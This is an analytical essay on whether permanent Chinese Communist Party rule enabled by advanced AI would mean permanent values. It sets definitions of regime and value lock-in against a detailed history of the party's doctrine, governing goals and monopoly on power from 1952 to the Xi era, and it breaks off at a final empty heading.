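# Would permanent Communist Party rule in China mean permanent values?

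## What is the difference between permanent rule and permanent values?

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has governed mainland China since 1949 and lets no other organisation compete with it for power. Some people who write about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence now ask what would follow if the party came to lead the world in that technology. Governments have always eventually fallen or changed, and part of their worry is that advanced AI might let the party avoid both, so that it would rule forever and always keep the values it held when it got the technology. But permanent rule doesn't imply permanent values, because a party can stay in power for a very long time while changing its goals.

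The disagreement appeared in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), posted on 22 October, argued that such a future would probably give most people decent lives but miss out on far greater value. The same day, a commenter called titotal objected that this was "an oddly static view of the future", as if the party's current values would last forever, when the worldview of China's leaders had changed massively several times within a century. titotal expected further change because the way an economy works shapes culture and government, so powerful AI ought to reshape them too. Perhaps, titotal suggested, people who had to work less would spend more time on moral philosophy.

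OscarD answered "Possibly". He added that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could also lock in its owners' values, so there would be more stasis unless the people in power deliberately chose otherwise.

The exchange stopped there, though the two of them may not have disagreed about much. OscarD, who works on AI governance and claims no particular expertise on China, did not dispute the history but replied that a new technology could make it a poor guide. OscarD's original post had also allowed for more change than titotal made out, since it suggested that a party with nothing left to fear might loosen its repression somewhat. But neither of them said which values had changed or which ones a machine might preserve, so it is hard to tell whether the history counts against the fear at all.

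### Two kinds of lock-in

"Regime lock-in" means that a ruler or organisation holds power indefinitely, whatever values it then pursues. "Value lock-in" is the point at which the range of values open to the powerful becomes much narrower, and after which they are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

Permanent rule and permanent values could each occur without the other. If the Communist Party still governed China in the year 3000 but had gone through a dozen incompatible programmes by then, that would be regime lock-in without value lock-in. China's past offers a rough example of the reverse. For most of the two thousand years before 1912, the Confucian classics stayed at the centre of official learning while dynasties rose and fell. Much of the creed outlived individual regimes, though it did not last forever.

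Writers on AI often treat permanent rule and permanent values as the same thing. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky used "lock-in" for a situation in which key things about a society, "such as who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant", stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. That definition works for asking whether the future will be stable, but it doesn't separate the CCP's hold on power from the permanence of its values. The party could stay in power while the dominant ideology changed every thirty years.

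The most careful treatment of the idea is *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values, and to build institutions that would pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The full text, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), is mostly about what would be feasible and says little about what is likely. It defines lock-in as a change in which the long-run outcome for some important feature of the world is in real doubt before a certain moment, and far fewer outcomes have any serious chance after it. In global value lock-in, many different values might have won out before that moment, but afterwards every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set and is very unlikely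 to leave it. The definition includes cases that eventually end, if they last for millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

The probabilities here are meant to be the forecasts of an observer who knows vastly more than we do and has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats things like the weather as random. They don't measure how certain any of us feels about China. A feature of the world is stable if this observer would consider it very likely to survive.

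The philosopher Toby Ord gave an older, simpler definition in *The Precipice* (2020). In the wording that Finnveden and colleagues quote from the book, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". Ord described the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which included extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form.

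They rejected Ord's wording because "impossible to change" doesn't specify who is unable to make the change. Suppose that seven people run China and could vote to legalise opposition parties tomorrow, but the system that selected them has made sure that none of them would ever want to. Ord's wording gives no clear answer about whether change is almost impossible here, because it would take only one meeting, but that meeting will never happen. The answer is even less clear if the decision-makers are artificial minds whose designers built them to dislike certain changes. Asking how probable the change is avoids this problem. The outcome is locked in because nobody who understood the seven people would expect them to legalise opposition parties.

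The authors admitted that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and is still willing to listen. A party that banned moral argument next year and a party that reached its conclusions after centuries of open debate could both count as locked in, though most people would see an enormous difference between them.

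Under this definition, titotal's objection looks weaker. Lock-in requires that the outcome be uncertain beforehand, so we would expect a party to swing between programmes before lock-in, and those swings tell us little about what happens afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but whose ball eventually settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past change is compatible with future stability, but not that change is slowing down. To judge that, we need to know what kept the party's values changing.

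Regime lock-in could also lead to value lock-in. Finnveden and his co-authors pointed out that a dominant group could achieve permanent stability in stages. It could first secure its position for a few decades, use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and decide only along the way what it wanted to fix in place. So someone who thinks the party's values are quite fluid today has a reason to care whether the party becomes impossible to remove.

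### Values with a recipe for change

MacAskill called the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knew, but he found the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests that nobody can change course, and he thought that in some of the central cases the powerful could do so whenever they liked but won't. He preferred "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if those effects should change our estimate of how good the future will be. This can be true even if society keeps changing throughout.

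In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes the world's dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. He wrote that we might expect the winner's system of government to change dramatically over time and still think that it matters for the long run which country won. If that is right, which country dominates could matter even if titotal is correct about every past change in the party's outlook. But MacAskill offered the example to illustrate a concept. He did not argue in the essay that a Chinese victory would be worse, or say how large the difference would be.

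MacAskill also considered the persistence of values, "including values that contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over ...", much more important than the survival of a particular person or regime. He defended this ranking only briefly, but the reason for it seems clear enough. What happens to people depends on what the powerful are trying to do, so if two organisations would do exactly the same things with the world, it hardly matters which of them is in charge.

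Someone's values can include a recipe for revising those values, which matters a great deal for China. A democrat's recipe might be to accept whatever the voters decide after free debate. A party leader's might be to adopt whatever programme makes China strong and keeps the party in charge. A leadership that followed this second recipe could preach class struggle in one decade, court foreign investors in the next and discipline its own billionaires in the one after. An outsider would think its values had changed each time, although its deepest commitment had stayed the same.

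The party's past changes of programme don't by themselves show that its values are open to change. That depends on how it chose between programmes. If it followed a fixed rule, a party with AGI might keep changing its policies for a million years and never move beyond a narrow set of aims. If its leaders were sometimes persuaded that they had been wrong about what mattered, the record is much more encouraging.

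Not every lasting recipe would be bad, either. Finnveden and colleagues thought it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter under OscarD's post, wrote that if power ends up concentrated, it seems especially important how the people who hold it prefer to work out what to do. That preference is part of their recipe, and we can only partly infer it from their present opinions.

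### Three things "the party's values" can mean

Even before anyone looks for a hidden recipe, the phrase "the party's values" covers at least three things, and they have not moved together.

*Doctrine* is the set of official formulas in the party's constitution, congress reports and resolutions. The party was founded to lead workers against owners, but in 2002 it changed its constitution to describe itself as the vanguard of the Chinese people and nation as well as of the working class, and opened membership to people from other social strata, including private business owners.

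The *governing goal* is what the party uses its power for. Under Mao Zedong, who led the party until his death in 1976, the goal for long periods was to remake society through class struggle. From the end of 1978, his successors put economic modernisation first.

The *party monopoly* is the rule that no other organisation may hold or compete for power. Eight small parties exist legally in China, but all of them accept the CCP's leadership. In 1998 activists tried to register the China Democracy Party, which did not accept it, and courts sentenced several of the founders to more than ten years in prison. The CCP was still enforcing its monopoly after two decades of market reform.

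Whether the party's values changed depends on whether "values" means its doctrine, its goals or its monopoly on power. In 1978 its goal changed a great deal, but it kept naming Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought as its guides, as it still does. In 2002 its doctrine changed, but economic growth remained the goal. The party kept its monopoly on power both times. People can therefore defend both "the party has transformed itself" and "the party has never changed", and they may argue for a long time without noticing that they are talking about different things.

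A single argument can also easily confuse one layer with another. Joseph_Chu, who commented under the same post, reasoned that the CCP is nominally still a communist party and is therefore more likely to spread the benefits of AGI in a generally egalitarian way, though Joseph_Chu allowed that the party might keep the benefits for itself. This reasoning treats doctrine as evidence of the governing goal. It may be some evidence, since people who profess a doctrine throughout their careers might come to believe parts of it. But it can't be very strong evidence, because the party's constitution named communism as the ultimate aim all through the years when inequality in China was rising steeply. OscarD made a smaller mistake of the same kind in remarking that Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine attributed to the current leader, surely isn't the last word on moral truth. That is no doubt true, but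 it leaves open whether anybody would use a superintelligent machine to preserve that text, rather than the rule of the people who wrote it.

The monopoly may not be a value at all. Leaders may want a rich and powerful China and see the monopoly as a tool, because they believe that only the party can deliver one. Or the monopoly may be their real aim, with socialism and growth as successive ways of justifying it. The China Democracy Party case fits both readings equally well, because either kind of leader would have jailed the founders. The two kinds would act differently only if keeping the monopoly would clearly damage the national goal, and even then the leaders may not believe that it would. If the monopoly is the real aim, the party's most basic value has stayed the same since 1949, through all the massive changes titotal describes.

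### Who decides, and where the party writes it down

Telling these layers apart requires some knowledge of how the party works. It has roughly 100 million members. Every five years, some two thousand delegates meet in a national congress, which hears a report from the leadership, amends the party constitution (separate from the state constitution) and elects a Central Committee. The 2022 congress elected 205 full members. The Central Committee holds full sessions, called plenums, normally at least once a year, and some of the party's largest changes of direction are named after the plenum that announced them. It also elects the Politburo (24 members in 2022), the Politburo's Standing Committee (seven members) and the general secretary, who heads the party.

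On paper, authority runs from the many to the few. In practice, the top leaders settle the lists of candidates beforehand, and the Standing Committee makes the most important decisions under the general secretary. A leader's title doesn't always show how much power he has. Mao ruled as chairman, a post the party abolished in 1982, and Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful man in China through the 1980s without being general secretary.

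The party constitution lists the bodies of ideas that members must take as their guide. Party leaders add to the list without removing earlier entries, so it includes both Mao's ideas and those of the men who dismantled his economy. The labels indicate rank, with "Thought" above "Theory". Mao's entry is Mao Zedong Thought, and the party added Deng Xiaoping Theory in 1997, some months after Deng's death. Jiang Zemin, who led the party through the 1990s, contributed the Three Represents. Its full Chinese title includes the word for "thought" but not Jiang's name, and the formula of his successor, Hu Jintao, doesn't include Hu's name either. Observers therefore look for a leader's name together with the word "Thought". Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, obtained both in 2017, becoming the first leader since Mao to do so while in office.

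## How did the party move from class struggle to market growth?

Besides its list of guiding ideas, the party has an official position on what China's main problem is. Marxists use "contradiction" for a conflict between opposed forces in society, and Mao taught that at any time one contradiction matters more than the rest. The party calls this the principal contradiction and derives its central task from it. If the main problem is that capitalists are resisting workers, the party's job is to defeat the capitalists, and if it is that the country is poor, the job is to produce more. Between 1952 and 1981 the party adopted each of these positions twice.

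The fullest official account of those years is the Communist Party of China's *Resolution on CPC History (1949-81)* (1981), the second of the party's three formal verdicts on its own past. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, supervised the drafting, so it is not neutral history. But it is a good guide to what the party officially believed at each point, and it is more candid in places than one might expect.

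### The principal contradiction, 1952 to 1958

From 1952 the party held that the principal contradiction was between the working class and the bourgeoisie, the people who owned businesses and employed others. It had already given landlords' fields to poorer peasants. It then set out to end almost all private ownership by turning private companies into joint ventures with the state and pressing peasants to pool their new land in cooperatives. By 1956 it had largely finished. In the 1981 resolution the party still counted this as a historic victory, though it admitted that it had moved too fast from the summer of 1955.

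The party then declared victory at its Eighth Congress in September 1956, the first since it came to power (China Daily, *The 8th National Congress*, 2010). In the main speech, *The Political Report of the Central Committee* (Liu, 1956), Liu Shaoqi, who ranked second to Mao, said the contest between socialism and capitalism "has now been decided". The congress said the principal contradiction was now between the people's demand for rapid economic and cultural development and an economy and culture that fell short of their needs.

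This wording allowed for a less combative way of governing. The congress held that class struggle still existed but that the state's basic task was to protect and expand production. Liu concluded that revolutionary methods no longer suited the country and that it needed a complete legal system. The congress wanted steady growth without "rash advance", and it warned against building a cult around any leader.

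The new line lasted about a year. In the spring of 1957 Mao encouraged people to criticise the party, and some criticised its monopoly of power. He recalled their complaints in *Be Activists in Promoting the Revolution* (Mao, 1957), a speech to the Central Committee on 9 October. They had written that the party monopolised everything and that it should abdicate and get down from its sedan chair, and Mao objected that it had only just climbed in.

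Two days earlier, in *Talk in the Enlarged Third Plenary Session of the 8th Central Committee* (Mao, 1957), he had told the same meeting that the primary contradiction was between the bourgeoisie and the proletariat, or wage workers. He accepted the Eighth Congress's view that the conflict was "fundamentally resolved" for the ownership of property, but he thought that the struggle over ideas and political power was unfinished. He explained that the capitalists had been submissive in 1956, and "today I emphasize this contradiction because they wanted to rebel." To avoid a fuss, he proposed keeping the new wording out of the report for the time being. Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, published this version of the talk in 1969, so its exact wording is uncertain. The party's 1977 text is less ambiguous about the change.

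Alice Miller, who studies the party's public language for signs of changes in direction, dates Mao's challenge to Liu to early 1957. In her chapter of *The Life of the Party* (Chiu, Kardon and Kelly, 2025), she quotes a speech in which Mao said that the question of whether socialism or capitalism would win "is not really settled yet". Mao gave that speech, *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions Among the People* (Mao, 1957), in February, but he added to it before the *People's Daily* printed it in June, after the critics had spoken. So the printed text can't show that he had already rejected Liu's position in February. His own explanation in October suggests that the criticism was a major reason he rejected it.

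If so, the party's official theory of Chinese society changed partly because people had questioned its right to rule. The practical result was the Anti-Rightist Campaign. Mao counted 60,000 "rightists" in October and expected 200,000 at most, but officials eventually labelled more than half a million people, many of whom lost their jobs or went to labour camps. The party later removed most of the labels. In its 1981 resolution, however, it still maintained that the counter-attack had been "entirely correct and necessary", because a handful of critics had wanted to replace the party's leadership. It regretted only that the campaign had been much too broad.

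At the second session of the Eighth Congress in May 1958, Liu delivered a report that restored the struggle between proletariat and bourgeoisie as the principal contradiction. Twenty months earlier, he had told the same congress that this struggle was decided. Peking Review's *The Second Session of the Eighth National Congress* (1958) printed the session's documents for foreign readers.

### The Great Leap Forward

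The party still wanted growth at this point, and tried to speed it up. In his speech of 9 October, Mao complained that in 1956 his colleagues had dropped the demand for "greater, faster, better and more economical results", and he asked them to restore it. He thought China could produce 20 million tonnes of steel a year after three five-year plans or a bit longer. In 1958 the party set out to double steel output in one year.

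In the Great Leap Forward, the party merged the cooperatives into people's communes, typically of several thousand households, which fed their members in communal kitchens and sent them out to dig canals or smelt scrap metal in backyard furnaces. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The state took its share based on the reported harvests, which were much larger than the real ones, and peasants starved.

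The Great Leap Forward was meant to make China rich and strong quickly, so it was as much an attempt at development as at social revolution. In its 1981 resolution, the party even praised Mao for proposing in 1958 to shift its work towards technology and construction, which it described as continuing the Eighth Congress line. But the method was utopian. Mao believed that organised enthusiasm could make up for missing machines and skills, and the communes were supposed to bring the country close to full communism within years.

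Class struggle became important once the plan failed. When the leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, they first tried to correct the worst errors. But when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap, Mao took this as an attack and launched a campaign against "Right opportunism" throughout the party. The correction stopped, and officials learned that reporting hunger could end their careers. Daniel Koss, another contributor to the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues, writes that ending the Leap at Lushan could arguably have prevented tens of millions of deaths.

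Most scholarly estimates of the famine's death toll run from about 15 million to 45 million, with many near 30 million. That is between 2 and 7 per cent of China's population at the time, which was roughly 650 million. The estimates differ so much because local records were poor and researchers must guess how many people would have died in normal years. In its 1981 resolution, the party gave no number. It wrote of "serious losses to our country and people" and blamed them on its own errors, natural disasters and the Soviet Union, which had cancelled its contracts.

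From the winter of 1960 Liu, Deng, the premier Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun repaired some of the damage by lowering targets and giving peasants more freedom. In some provinces officials let individual households farm collective land. Deng defended this in 1962 by saying that a cat's colour doesn't matter so long as it catches mice.

### From 1962 to the Cultural Revolution

Mao stopped the drift at a Central Committee plenum in September 1962. In 1957 he had spoken of a contradiction that belonged to the transition from capitalism to socialism, which would presumably end. Now he claimed that the bourgeoisie would survive throughout the whole historical period of socialism, would keep attempting a comeback, and would become the source of "revisionism" inside the party itself. (Revisionism was his term for communists who abandon revolution, as he thought the Soviet leaders had.)

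This changed who counted as the enemy. In 1957 Mao could still estimate the size of the bourgeoisie and its intellectuals, at about 30 million people including dependents. They were mostly former owners and educated professionals. By early 1965 the main target of a campaign in the countryside had become "those Party persons in power taking the capitalist road", although none of them owned a factory or an estate. Class had come to mean a political attitude, so a leader could accuse anyone of being a class enemy.

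The Cultural Revolution, which began in May 1966, applied the idea to the whole country. Mao held that capitalist-minded officials had taken over most organisations and had a headquarters inside the Central Committee. He thought only an uprising from below could remove them, and that China would need to repeat such revolutions many times. Students and workers attacked teachers, managers and party secretaries. Party offices in much of the country stopped working, and Mao had to send in the army. Liu died in custody in 1969. Most estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to around two million. Many of the deaths were in the countryside, and soldiers, militias and officials killed many of the victims while restoring order.

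Under Mao, class struggle was a governing goal as well as a slogan. He certainly used it to destroy rivals, but he already dominated the party before 1966, and he damaged the organisation through which he ruled. A leader who only wanted to stay in charge would have had less damaging ways to do so. The evidence fits better with a man who also wanted an equal society and feared that officials were becoming a new privileged class.

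### The Third Plenum and the end of class labels

Mao died in September 1976, and his colleagues arrested his closest radical allies a month later. The party's goal stayed the same at first. Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided, and the 1977 party congress reaffirmed the theories of the Cultural Revolution.

At its Third Plenum in December 1978, the Eleventh Central Committee dropped the slogan "Take class struggle as the key link" and moved the focus of the party's work to "socialist modernization". As Miller describes the announcement, the party would from then on judge itself by whether it produced economic growth and raised living standards.

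Millions of people felt the change first through their class labels. During land reform, officials had given every rural family a label, such as landlord, rich peasant or poor peasant. Children inherited the label, and a bad one could keep them out of university, the army or a decent job long after their parents had lost their land. From 1979 the party reclassified the great majority of former landlords and rich peasants as working people. It did the same for former businessmen, on the grounds that the state had remoulded them. It also decided that small traders and pedlars had never belonged to the bourgeoisie, and it cleared Liu's name.

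Farming changed more gradually. The plenum's draft rules on agriculture still forbade dividing the land among households. But villages in poor regions were already doing so, and provincial leaders protected some of them. Under the arrangement that spread nationwide in the early 1980s, the village still owned the land and each household farmed its own plots. The household delivered a fixed amount to the state and the collective and could eat or sell the rest. The party also raised the prices it paid for crops and allowed village markets to reopen. Peasants now gained directly from working harder, as they rarely had under the communes.

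### The verdict on Mao

The leaders who had reversed Mao's policies still needed to explain why his party should go on ruling. Some liberal members wanted to repudiate him entirely, but the party's 1981 resolution called him a great revolutionary whose merits outweighed his errors, including gross mistakes during the Cultural Revolution. According to Joseph Fewsmith's *Mao's Shadow*, the resolution's drafters still had to criticise his "leftist" errors harshly to justify both the turn to economic construction and the return to power of the people Mao had purged.

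The drafters solved the problem by separating Mao from Mao Zedong Thought. They defined Mao Zedong Thought as the party's collective wisdom, to which other leaders had contributed, and reduced its "living soul" to seeking truth from facts, staying close to the masses, and national independence. They could then write that Mao's theories about the Cultural Revolution were "obviously inconsistent" with Mao Zedong Thought, which let the party keep the doctrine while dropping the ideas Mao had cared about most in his last decade.

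The party also adopted a new principal contradiction, between the people's growing material and cultural needs and backward social production. It accepted that class struggle would continue within certain limits. It had already insisted, in Deng's Four Cardinal Principles of 1979, that nobody could question its leadership.

The party presented this shift as the correction of a factual mistake, not a change of values. By its account, Mao had thought that a hostile class was about to retake power, but no such class existed, so the party had been pursuing the wrong task. Because a principal contradiction describes the state of society, the party can change the description, and the task with it, while claiming to want what it has always wanted. Some of the leaders surely did experience the shift as a correction, especially those who had always preferred Liu's view. But Mao and Deng also disagreed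 about values. Deng was willing to let some people become rich before others, and Mao would have regarded that as a defeat even if the economic results had been excellent.

### From a planned economy to a market one

The party used to say that a socialist economy made "products", which the state planned and allocated, while "commodities" were goods that people bought and sold. In October 1984 the leadership declared that China had a "socialist commodity economy". Miller calls this a compromise, since it let the party expand markets while the word "market" was still too sensitive to include in the name. The party began to loosen its control of state factories the same year, though dismantling the old system of state and collective enterprises took until the late 1990s.

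Private employers were even harder to reconcile with Marxism, because Marx had defined the capitalist by his use of hired labour. Rules from the early 1980s allowed a household business to take on up to seven helpers and apprentices, and some party economists supported the limit with a calculation in Marx's *Capital*. Businesses soon exceeded it, and for several years the leadership waited to see what would happen. In 1987 the party announced that China was only in the "primary stage of socialism", which might last a century, and that an underdeveloped country could use many kinds of ownership during this stage. In 1988 it amended the state constitution to give private firms legal standing.

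After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, conservatives questioned whether markets were leading China to capitalism. Deng, by then retired from his formal posts, travelled to the southern boom town of Shenzhen in early 1992 to revive the reforms. He argued that planning and markets were both tools and that neither defined a social system. That October the Fourteenth Congress adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy".

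The party adopted each formula after people were already doing what it described. Households had farmed separately for years, and traders had long sold at market prices, before the party gave these practices a socialist name. The names still mattered, because an official who tolerated a private workshop in 1983 was taking a political risk, while by 1993 he could cite a congress report in his defense.

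### What changed for ordinary people

China built a good deal of industry under Mao. According to the 1981 resolution, industrial fixed assets were worth more than 27 times as much in 1980 as in 1952. Life expectancy also rose, despite the famine, from around forty when the party took power to the mid-sixties by the late 1970s. But people didn't consume much of the extra output. By the party's own figures, average consumption per person nearly doubled between 1952 and 1980 after adjusting for prices, or about 2.5 per cent growth a year. Grain output nearly doubled too, but the population grew by more than 70 per cent, so there was only about a seventh more grain per person after 28 years.

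Incomes grew much faster after 1978. According to official statistics, the real income of the average rural resident more than tripled between 1978 and 1992, growing about 9 per cent a year, while urban incomes more than doubled. Some of the early rural gain came from higher crop prices, so we can't credit all of it to the change in incentives under household farming.

Poverty fell a great deal, though the size of the fall depends heavily on the poverty line used. By the government's line at the time, which was extremely low, 250 million rural people were poor in 1978 and about 80 million in the early 1990s. By the World Bank's later line of $1.90 a day, adjusted for prices, about 88 per cent of Chinese people were poor in 1981 and more than half in 1993. Most of the fall by this second measure therefore came after the 1992 congress.

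In 1978 the authorities counted only about 150,000 self-employed people in China's towns and cities. By 1992 nearly 25 million people in town and country worked in registered household businesses, and about two million more worked in larger private firms. The state's share of industrial output fell from more than three quarters to about half, but collectives, many of them belonging to townships and villages, produced most of the rest. China in 1992 therefore had a fast-growing market economy in which openly private companies were still small. Anthony Saich, who also wrote for the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues, puts the private sector's share of the economy today at 60 per cent.

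### Lowenthal's two phases

The political scientist Richard Lowenthal had expected a shift like this. In a 1970 essay, as Miller summarises it, he argued that communist regimes move from a revolutionary phase, in which they seek an equal society, to a post-revolutionary phase, in which they seek modernisation. He called these two aims utopia and development.

Moving from class struggle to economic growth forces the party to change how it rules. A party trying to overturn society needs members who are good at leading campaigns against class enemies, but to run a modern economy it needs engineers and managers, and it has to consult them. Modernisation also produces ordinary conflicts over wages, contracts and land, which courts handle better than mass campaigns do. Lowenthal dated the Soviet Union's transition to 1961, when its party adopted a programme that stressed technology and living standards.

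Miller finds the same pattern in China after 1978. The party passed its first criminal code in 1979. In 1983 it launched a two-year campaign to remove officials who had risen through the Cultural Revolution, and it recruited technically trained people to replace them. In speeches, it stopped dividing society into hostile classes and, by the late 1990s, referred to "strata" with different interests. These changes support Lowenthal reasonably well, since he wrote while Mao was still alive and class struggle was official policy.

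The scheme is too tidy, however. The Soviet programme of 1961 also made the utopian promise that the current generation would live under full communism. The Great Leap likewise pursued both utopia and steel production. And China had apparently entered the post-revolutionary phase in 1956, then left it for two decades. Miller deals with this by treating the whole period before 1978 as a contest between the two aims. That seems right, but it means that the move from one to the other isn't automatic and that a sufficiently powerful leader could reverse it.

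If Lowenthal was broadly right that revolutionary parties tend to give up utopia for development eventually, his thesis also weakens titotal's appeal to history. The party's record would then be a single transition of this kind, with a long relapse in the middle, and would give us little reason to expect further changes in its aims.

### Was 1978 a return to 1956?

Miller goes further and calls the 1978 plenum "a full-scale restoration" of the 1956 party line. She points out that the plenum's announcement borrowed language from Liu's report, with careful omissions that made it look as if Mao had approved.

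The party's shift after 1978 can reasonably be seen as a return to earlier positions. The principal contradiction it identified in 1981 was very close to the one it had identified at the Eighth Congress in 1956, and in its 1981 resolution it declared that congress's line correct. Many of the people were also the same. Deng had presented the revised party constitution to the 1956 congress, and Chen Yun, who had argued for realistic targets before the Cultural Revolution, returned to the top leadership in 1978. Even household farming had a precedent in the recovery after the famine. In the resolution, the party listed several proposals from before 1966, including a system of "production responsibility" in agriculture, and stated that they had remained vital ever since.

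When the party summarised the Eighth Congress in 1981, it kept the part about people's needs but left out a sentence that described the contradiction as one between an advanced social system and backward productive forces. Mao had objected to that sentence in 1957.

The bigger difference is in what the party meant by development. The delegates to the Eighth Congress in 1956 celebrated the near-abolition of private business. They still intended to complete the transformation of ownership, and they expected growth to come from state planning. Chen Yun suggested at the congress that free markets might supplement the plan, but nobody there proposed making them the basis of the economy. By 1992 the party had undone much of what the congress celebrated by returning farmland to household use, legalising private employers and inviting in foreign investors.

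Miller is right about the goal that the party restored in 1978, but her description fits the following fourteen years much less well. The party's statements of what China most needed alternated between two programmes, both of which its leaders had set out by 1956. The party did adopt new methods, which eventually included things that Mao and Liu would both have called capitalism. It has therefore had fewer distinct goals than "changed massively several times" suggests, but its leaders were willing to give up public ownership of most of the economy, which many of them had once considered the point of the revolution.

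## Has Xi Jinping changed the party's values again?

After adopting the market economy and before Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, the party added two more formulas to its doctrine. Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, each introduced one to deal with a consequence of economic growth.

Jiang had to decide how the party should treat the newly rich. After the Tiananmen protests the party had barred private business owners from joining, but many existing members went into business anyway, and by 2000 about a fifth of private entrepreneurs belonged to the party. Early that year Jiang began to say that the party must represent China's advanced productive forces, its advanced culture and the basic interests of most of its people. Under this vague-sounding formula, known as the Three Represents, a factory owner could plausibly claim to be an advanced productive force,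 and in July 2001 Jiang proposed admitting business owners openly. Orthodox Marxists protested, and the leadership closed two of their magazines. The party wrote the formula into its constitution in 2002, as Jiang stepped down.

In the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues, Alice Miller explains the move as self-protection. Rich and well-organised people might one day mount an effective opposition, so it was safer to have them pursue their interests inside the party. If she is right, the party made a large change to its doctrine to protect its monopoly on power, while keeping its goal of growth.

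Hu had to deal with the damage that growth had done, such as pollution and neglected villages. His Scientific Outlook on Development called for balanced, sustainable growth that "puts people first". His government abolished the ancient tax on farming in 2006 and extended health insurance in the countryside. The party put this doctrine into its constitution in 2007 but didn't add it to the list of guiding ideas until Hu retired in 2012. Hu adjusted the goal of growth without replacing it, and the economy grew by about 10 per cent a year while he was in charge.

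### A new contradiction and a new Thought

At the party congress of October 2017, Xi announced the first new principal contradiction, the party's term for the country's main problem, since 1981. "Unbalanced and inadequate development", which could not meet people's growing needs for a better life, replaced backward production. Officials explained that quantity was no longer the problem because China already led the world in many kinds of production and made too much of some goods.

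This changed doctrine at its most important point but changed the governing goal much less. Michal Vavřík, in the Institute of International Relations' *19th CPC Congress*, points out that documents from Hu's time had already raised similar concerns, and that their rank and Xi's personal backing were new. He also suggests that the party was choosing to base its right to rule on quality of life and China's standing in the world instead of growth. That would have been prudent, because growth was already slowing.

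The same congress put Xi Jinping Thought into the constitution, which surprised some specialists. A few months earlier, in *Xi Jinping and the Party's "Guiding Ideology"*, Miller had studied how the party honoured past leaders and judged that it would probably treat Xi as it had treated Hu, with a respectful paragraph first and full status five years later. She had found no reference to "Xi Jinping Thought" in any authoritative statement, and she relied on precedents that Xi proved willing to break. She also wrote that a formula bearing his name would mean he was politically stronger than Jiang or Hu had been.

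Xi Jinping Thought changed doctrine mainly by raising Xi's rank. Much of it restated existing policy, and it gave officials no new goal, but it made it harder to disagree with Xi without appearing to disagree with the party. In his report to the congress, Xi also revived a Mao-era slogan that the party governs everything, in every field and every part of the country. China Media Project's *The Tea Leaves of Xi Era Discourse* (2017) traces similar language to the congress report of 1973 and notes that Xi's report used the word "authority" more often than any earlier one.

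In March 2018 the national legislature voted by 2,958 to two to remove the president's limit of two five-year terms. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and the post of general secretary never had a formal limit, but the presidential limit had let people predict roughly when a leader would leave. Removing it meant that Xi could go on setting the party's doctrine and governing goal for as long as he controlled the party, though the removal itself changed neither.

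### History, tradition and the rich

The party issued its third historical resolution in November 2021 and devoted more than half of it to Xi's nine years in office. Mao had used the 1945 resolution to reject his rivals' version of the past, and Deng had used the 1981 resolution to repudiate Mao's last campaigns. Xi had no similar dispute to settle, and his resolution affirmed the basic conclusions of the earlier two. It again condemned the Cultural Revolution, though briefly. It gave Xi a larger place in party doctrine but did not change the party's goal.

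Daniel Koss, writing in the same collection as Miller, is more worried about what Xi has done to the study of party history. In Hebei province, inspectors spent two months in each of the two official history offices, and the historians had to report half a year later on how they had improved. Koss thinks that the party has started to justify its rule by its glorious past because relying on economic performance is risky when growth slows. He argues that the party may lose the ability to learn from its mistakes, since Xi tells officials to use history as a mirror but refers only to successes. That could make it much harder for the party to change course later. The leaders who abandoned class struggle could do so partly because they were able to discuss, at least among themselves, how badly it had gone.

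Xi also changed the party's attitude to Chinese tradition. In July 2021 he called on members to combine Marxism with China's "fine traditional culture", as well as with its practical conditions. This reversed earlier doctrine, since the party's founders had come out of a movement that blamed Confucian tradition for China's weakness, and Mao's followers ran a national campaign against Confucius in 1974. The party's goal may not have changed, though. As Miller notes, the party had declared in 1986 that all Chinese who supported modernisation under its leadership were patriots, whether or not they believed in Marxism. By presenting itself as the heir of a civilisation, the party gains another claim to rule that depends on neither class struggle nor fast growth.

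"Common prosperity" looked for a while like a bigger change. The phrase dates from the 1950s, and Deng had said common prosperity would come eventually, after some people got rich first. In August 2021 Xi made it an immediate task and said that the state should adjust excessive incomes. Regulators had already stopped the share sale of Ant, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, and the government had just banned most for-profit school tutoring. Alibaba and Tencent, China's two largest internet companies, each pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) to social causes.

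If the party had continued in this direction, equality would have become a governing goal again for the first time since Mao. But Xi warned in the same year against welfare that supports lazy people, and in 2022 the government postponed a wider trial of property tax. The official measure of income inequality barely moved. In February 2025 Xi invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, to a meeting and encouraged them to invest. Common prosperity changed official language and made private companies more careful, but it did not produce much redistribution.

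### Security alongside growth

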